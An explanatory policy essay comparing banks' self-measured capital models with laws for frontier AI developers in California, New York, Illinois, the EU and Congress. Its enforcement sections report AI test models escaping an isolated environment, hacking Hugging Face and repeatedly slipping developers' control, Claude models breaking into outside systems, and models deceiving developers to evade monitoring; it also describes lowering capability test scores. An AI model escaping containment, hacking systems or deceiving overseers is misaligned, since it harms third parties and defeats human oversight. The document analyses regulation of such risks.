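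Suppose a bank lends 100 million and its model produces a risk weight of 50 per cent. The capital it needs is

100 million × 50% × 8% = 4 million

If the model produces a weight of 35 per cent instead, the bank needs

100 million × 35% × 8% = 2.8 million

The bank has freed 1.2 million of capital even though the borrower is no safer. It can pay that money to its owners or use it to support more loans, because 4 million of capital is now enough for nearly 143 million of lending. If the original loan loses 3 million, the 2.8 million now held against it will not cover the loss, as the earlier 4 million would have.

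### What the banks reported

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German central bank records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample chose to use internal models, but those banks made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also estimated default probabilities for the loans that had not yet moved, although those estimates did not affect their required capital. The economists could therefore find firms that had borrowed from two banks in the same year, where one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not.

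Where the estimate affected a bank's capital requirement, it was 22 to 29 per cent lower. For a typical borrower, correcting it would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banks underestimated risk much more among the borrowers they rated safest. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

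The period began with a financial crisis, when even a model built in good faith might have been too optimistic. But the gap continued through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules were about right or slightly too high. The banks also charged more interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that they knew the risk. The interest-rate evidence is weaker, because the economists had to infer the rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

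None of this required fraud. The underestimates were larger for loans made after the reform, and banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which supervisors would have noticed. A bank may have left out a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers, for example, without breaking any rule. Behn and colleagues could not exclude a more innocent explanation. The bank whose model gives a firm the lowest probability of default may offer the best terms and win its business, so the new loans will include many whose risk the model underestimates. But this does not easily explain why banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities for the same firm in the same year.

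The link with weak capital also appears in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default with the median for the same loan, using data on 15 banks and 14,870 loans. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower gave estimates that were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. The link also held within individual banks over time, so a bank's lasting attitude to risk can't explain it. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, which have less public information available and so leave banks more discretion.

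These American figures show only that banks disagree, since the median bank could also be wrong. In the German study the underestimates were largest for the safest borrowers, while in the American study the link with capital was stronger for riskier ones. Each team attributes its result to the shape of the same regulatory formula, so that explanation is less convincing than the link with capital, which both found. Not all banks seem to behave this way. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences between nine American banks, but only a few set default probabilities systematically high or low.

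International supervisors ran their own comparison in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), for which 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The committee estimated how much a bank's capital ratio would change from 10 per cent if its risk weights matched the median. The change would be less than one percentage point for 22 banks, but could be as much as two points in either direction for the most extreme. The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but disagreed about how risky they were. Their risk weights differed least for companies and most for governments. The committee thought that a shortage of data on borrowers that rarely default might be part of the reason.

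The same report contains the best evidence for internal models. Among more than 100 major banks, up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for loans reflected real differences in the banks' assets. The models were doing much of what regulators wanted, which the flat weights of 1988 could not do.

### Floors and other backstops

Regulators have responded by relying less on banks' own estimates. In 2017 they agreed on an output floor, which prevents a bank's modelled requirement from falling below 72.5 per cent of the one that standard risk weights would produce. They had already introduced a leverage ratio, which requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk. The international minimum is 3 per cent.

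Both rules apply to a bank's total, so the table assumes that all the bank's loans are like the one above and have a standard weight of 100 per cent.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital per 100 million lent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight | 100% × 8% | 8 million |
| Bank's model, higher estimate | 50% × 8% | 4 million |
| Bank's model, lower estimate | 35% × 8% | 2.8 million |
| Output floor | 72.5% × 100% × 8% | 5.8 million |
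| Leverage ratio | 3% of the loan | 3 million |

With the floor in place, this bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from 50 to 35 per cent. But choosing safer borrowers doesn't reduce its capital requirement either. The 1988 rule had the same flaw, and so does the leverage ratio, though it is even harder to manipulate. The leverage ratio works best as a backstop, set low enough that it rarely determines the capital requirement of a bank with honest estimates and an ordinary mix of loans.

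Stress tests use the regulator's estimate of losses instead of the bank's. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, calculates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and sets part of the bank's capital requirement accordingly. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to invite public comment on the models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years. Banks will be better able to challenge a bad model, but also to arrange their business around a test they know in advance.

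Regulators have adopted the other repairs unevenly. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued with two other agencies in March, would make the largest American banks use one standard method for loans. Banks could still use internal models for market risk, the risk of losses on the securities they trade. The agencies rejected an output floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. American regulators had fought to get such floors into the 2017 agreement, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*.

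Ending self-measurement for loans need not raise banks' capital requirements. The March proposals would cut large banks' requirements by about 4.8 per cent, while a 2023 plan would have raised them by about 20 per cent, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The rules were still pending on 17 November, when the Federal Reserve asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over them. The suit accuses Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposal (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

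American regulators have already loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks. The change took effect on 1 April 2026 and lowers the affected holding companies' requirements by less than 2 per cent, according to Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*. Greg Baer, who heads a bank lobby group, welcomed it in FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* because the risk-based rules, rather than the leverage ratio, would now limit banks. The leverage ratio is a backstop, so it should not be the main limit if the risk-based rules are sound.

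The European Union still lets banks use internal models for loans and is phasing in the output floor. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reported that the full floor would raise banks' risk charges by 8 per cent on average by 2033. European officials are now considering ways to soften the floor, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would save banks the most. *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) explains that the American retreat has made the decision harder.

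A senior French supervisor has also called for changes to the floor, saying that reviews and repairs of the models have already dealt with the unexplained differences (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Supervisors could test this claim by having the banks rate identical borrowers again. The long dispute suggests that AI regulators should set any crude backstop early, before developers have built their businesses around their own measurements.

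### Thresholds that developers measure themselves

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may have to add safeguards, delay a release or notify the government, so a low test score can save it money, as a low default estimate does for a bank. The developer can get a low score without lying. For example, it might give the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time, or skip the extra training that would bring out a hidden ability. Each choice may be defensible, and the developer's staff may not notice that they all lower the score.

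Approving the developer's testing method in advance would not be enough. German supervisors had approved the banks' models, but they had hundreds to check, examined them one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. The banks knew things that the supervisors had no routine way to learn, as Boeing did when the FAA delegated checks to it.

The economists found the pattern because several banks had estimated the same thing. An AI regulator could create a similar comparison by having two outside teams test a model without seeing the developer's results. It could also look for evidence that the developer produces for another purpose, as the interest rate was for the banks. If a company reports that its model can't carry out long research projects, but sells it to customers for that work or relies on it internally, the regulator should ask the company to explain the discrepancy.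 The American results suggest that the regulator should look hardest at firms under pressure, such as a developer that is short of money and has a model just below a threshold.

In the Basel Committee's comparison, banks ranked borrowers by risk much more consistently than they estimated how large each borrower's risk was. If AI tests have the same weakness, they may show that a new model is better at hacking than the last one without showing reliably whether it exceeds a fixed threshold.

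Computing power used in training is the closest thing AI has to a leverage ratio. It is a poor guide to what a model can do, but a developer would find it hard to hide a large training run. A law could impose basic duties on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and let the developer's own tests add to those duties but never remove them. OpenAI's proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, could also serve as the threshold. Developers would learn to build more capable models that stay below either limit, so the regulator would have to keep revising the limits.

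### How errors come to light

A bank's estimates can eventually be checked against actual defaults. If it puts the chance of default at 0.06 per cent for 10,000 borrowers, it should see about six defaults in a year, and 53 would show that the estimate was too low. With only 200 such borrowers, the true rate in the German data would produce about one default a year, which could be bad luck, so even in banking it can take years to correct an estimate.

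Evidence that a developer has underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe may never come in time. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will cause one at 1 in 100,000 a year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Even at the true rate, there is a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the developer's record would then look just as good as if its estimate had been right. A bank that has underestimated its risks also still has some capital to absorb the losses, whereas money set aside by a developer could compensate some victims but not undo the harm.

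This is a serious objection to letting developers measure their own compliance with a risk threshold. It has less force against capability thresholds, because an outside team can repeat a hacking test within days, without waiting for an attack. A score higher than the developer reported would show that the developer's figure was wrong, though a low score could still mean that the team had not tried hard enough.

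## Laws that set duties for AI developers: California, New York and the European Union

The first American laws on frontier models leave more to the company than bank regulation does. A bank may estimate its own risks, but regulators decide how much capital it must hold for a given estimate. California requires each large developer to publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its plans for dealing with them, and can fine a developer that does not follow what it published. The European Union sets more of the duties itself and has stronger powers to enforce them. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

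### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. His office called SB 53 the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

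A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and chooses safeguards. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't set how strict any threshold should be, and the framework doesn't need official approval. But the developer must comply with its framework, so promises that companies used to make voluntarily are now legal duties.

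The developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The report can come out with the model, so officials have no period in which to object before release.

The law gives the state some information about internal deployment, which China's filing rules do not cover. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

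The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few events qualify. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law unless someone was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only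 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. By Feaver's reasoning, a single fine of that size would not deter a breach worth more than $1 million to the company. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

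### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers.

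The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word but gives the state more power to oversee developers. Developers have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They need the state's agreement to send summaries of internal risks less often than every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could respond to some gaps without passing another law.

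A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence but, unlike a filing in China, involves no approval. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

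Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the audits do not start until 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that Illinois did not create a system for licensing the auditors. The auditors will check compliance with the law, so a company that follows a weak framework might still pass.

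### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the European market. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

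Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties address the risk directly, whereas SB 53 mainly requires a developer to explain how it deals with the risk and then do what it said.

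In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time they release a model, they also submit a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. In some cases they can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Signatories can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

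The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. Developers have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is injured.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

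| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Due by release | Public report | Public report | Public report | Report to the AI Office, under the code |
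| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

### Regulating the developer or the model

All four laws use training computation to decide which models they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is the wrong starting point. They would apply the law to the few large companies at the frontier, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States. A company might be covered if it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing.

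They point out that no research has found that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047 chose the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The number soon became a worse guide to what models could do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this kind also perform better when they use more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

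How to count the operations is open to dispute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The model is covered if both count, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but exempt if only the training does. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs, models that keep learning after release, and a small model whose design came from a larger one. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

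Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer at the frontier, leaving regulators less time for those that are. Raising the threshold would help with that, but not with small models that are unusually capable. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, also describes model size alone as a poor basis for coverage.

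Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from what a company does, not from a property of one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, for instance, or leak the methods behind a new model. If the law covers the whole company, officials can examine its security and internal deployment without first deciding which model is responsible.

SB 53 partly does this, with its revenue test, whistleblower rules and reports on internal use. But it requires a framework and release reports only for models above the computing threshold, so a large developer could release a small, very capable model without either. The revenue test also leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet, which a test based on spending would cover.

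A spending test would still miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It also wouldn't help a regulator decide which of a large developer's models to examine most closely. Spending seems the better test for choosing which companies to supervise, and regulators could then use capability tests to identify which of their models need more attention. A computing threshold could remain as a backstop for companies that the spending test misses.

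The European Commission can change its threshold as technology develops. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model the company had placed in its own "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Such a dispute depends largely on the wording of the developer's own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

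A much more serious case followed in July, when models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

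It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The category for models that deceive their developer might apply, but the state would have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want to lower the reporting threshold so that the law covers such hacks.

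Bonta relied on older laws, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful conduct, so a breach of SB 53 could support that claim, but press accounts of the suit do not mention one. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes once against both named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

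Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI told CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. OpenAI may have been singled out unfairly, but its response also suggests that the problem goes beyond one company's framework. No court has ruled on the claims.

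The European Commission is considering the same attack, as well as incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, but may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, after sending each company two requests, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

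Both companies signed the code of practice, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption may also not cover one of the two OpenAI models, since CBS News describes only the other as unreleased.

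Under the official's reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would be less able to prevent one. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, officials have no clear basis for inspecting the test environment beforehand.

### Who writes the standard

Critics of the American laws object that developers write the standards by which the state then judges them. In a letter to Senate leaders, 20 organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for compulsory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter on 16 September (ARI, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, was among the individuals who also signed it.

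The text of SB 53 supports the criticism. The attorney general can enforce precise promises, so a developer takes less legal risk by writing in general terms. A developer also has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a safeguard and release a model before outsiders knew about the change. The release report and the ban on misleading statements limit this, but they don't prevent a developer from openly adopting a weak standard.

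American meat inspectors can find a plant's plan inadequate, and the British offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case. SB 53 gives California officials neither power over a developer's framework. The criticism applies less to the EU, where the Commission can test a model and require more safeguards whatever the developer's framework says. But the code lets developers propose the level of risk they consider acceptable, so how strict the EU's rules are in practice will depend largely on how often the AI Office disagrees.

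Enforcement so far does not show that government-written standards would have worked better. The laws are new, and nobody outside the state knows what developers have submitted in confidence. But the July attack suggests that officials could start now with rules for isolating a dangerous model during tests, monitoring it continuously and reporting any escape to the state. They would find it much harder to set a threshold for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or deceive its developer, because experts still disagree about how to measure those abilities. A government standard for them would probably borrow heavily from the developers' own methods at first.

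### California's move towards state standards

California began to change its approach in September 2026. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. After the summer's hacks, he ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and to recommend further changes by 16 November, including some from the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

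The resulting report proposes that the state, rather than developers, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The checks would cover training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News. Developers would still decide whether to release each model.

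Companies that hire their own auditors can also stop hiring them. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports proposals to let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and to let it assign auditors to developers itself. Assignment would address a weakness that British offshore regulation still has, because oil companies there choose their own verifiers.

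The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more kinds of incident. It also proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use for that work, which would give officials some evidence before they set a limit.

The most forceful proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Large developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

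California's proposal is much more precise than the export-control letter that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Under it, officials might still have acted on the first report of a jailbreak, but Anthropic could have asked a judge to consider its evidence that weaker models could do the same things. The power could also help with models still inside a company, but not with models whose weights have been published. California's officials will not have this power unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes the proposals. Congress could also override some state laws of this kind.

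## Proposals in Congress and from AI developers in late 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sponsors have since dropped the plan to override state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress in early December. None would override stronger state laws, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating models, and a power to block dangerous ones.

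Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three proposals that would require approval for each release. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary promises fail because companies that take more care fall behind their competitors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal standards. The FRONTIER Act is closer to setting goals for developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan as co-sponsor, and Trahan has since revised it without his formal support.

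Two other proposals would limit the government more. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would allow 30 days for a review plus a further 30. After that, the developer could release the model even if the review was unfinished. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which officials would have to ask a judge to block a release.

Any bill will need Republican votes. After November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will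 have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal regulator | Until it approves the release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | If there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
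| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge, at the department's request | If there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

### Government evaluators or private verifiers

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release. They would not depend on the developer for their pay, and they could see problems that never appear in a written report.

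But the draft gives important powers to CAISI, the department's testing body, which is currently weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, but its results had little influence on the decision. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In November it still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). More money would not make CAISI independent, so its evaluators might still hesitate to fail a model from a company the president favours, or to pass one from a company he dislikes.

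*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensed private verifiers. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and the best independent work comes from a few small groups that rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A market for verification would bring these groups money and staff, but they would be paid by the companies they assess.

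The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tried to limit this conflict. A verifier would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, but it would work less well for rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could go years without a failure that exposed its mistake.

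Anthropic's draft has looser rules. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer couldn't buy a good result, but it might still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time.

Both kinds of evaluator would have to use immature tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, warns that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

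### The standard a model must meet

The groups that asked Senate leaders for government-set standards in September also wanted states to be free to go further, according to their letter, which ARI published. The SAFE AI Act would provide both. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would probably have had a simple claim against OpenAI after the July hack.

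The July version of FRONTIER used a different standard. A verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model will contribute to a cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage. The expected harm is

5% × $2 billion = $100 million

A model worth $500 million to its users would pass even if the developer had left out a $1 million safeguard that would have removed most of the risk. Under Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, an oil company could not leave out such a safeguard. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills, and Hashim and colleagues say it has no binding federal safety standards.

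The July bill used spending as one test of which developers it covered, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended. Verification applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise these figures and the computing threshold by regulation but not lower them, so they would have had no way to cover a small model that proved unusually dangerous.

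The July bill was stricter on incidents than California's SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable incidents even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the July hack. Such definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

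### Deadlines, silence and appeals

If officials do nothing, a model stays unreleased when the law requires their approval, but can be released when the law only lets them block it. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, unless the law treated silence as consent. Delays would cost developers money, so they would have a strong interest in a well-funded regulator. Under the American AI Security Act, slow officials would delay a release by at most 60 days.

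The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar design, in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can release it once a deadline passes. The requirement is then only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate every frontier release in time. Even with a small testing body, the waiting period has some value because it gives officials time to find a clear danger and use another power. But a government could reduce the number of reviews by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

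Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a full written one. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. By Feaver's reasoning, this is a much better deterrent than SB 53's $1 million, because the fine grows every day and a blocked model is easy to detect if it stays on sale.

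This power would have been the only one federal officials could use against a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not have used such a risk to justify a letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market, but they could still have tried to justify export controls on other grounds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the July bill as mainly about visibility, but with "a big stick attached".

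Anthropic's draft would have given the government less power. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, explains that evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The events of June support his argument, since officials shut down two models within hours and without a judge. But the legal basis for that order was doubtful, so the draft would replace a fast, uncertain power with a slower, more secure one. The delay would be a serious weakness if a developer was about to publish a model's weights.

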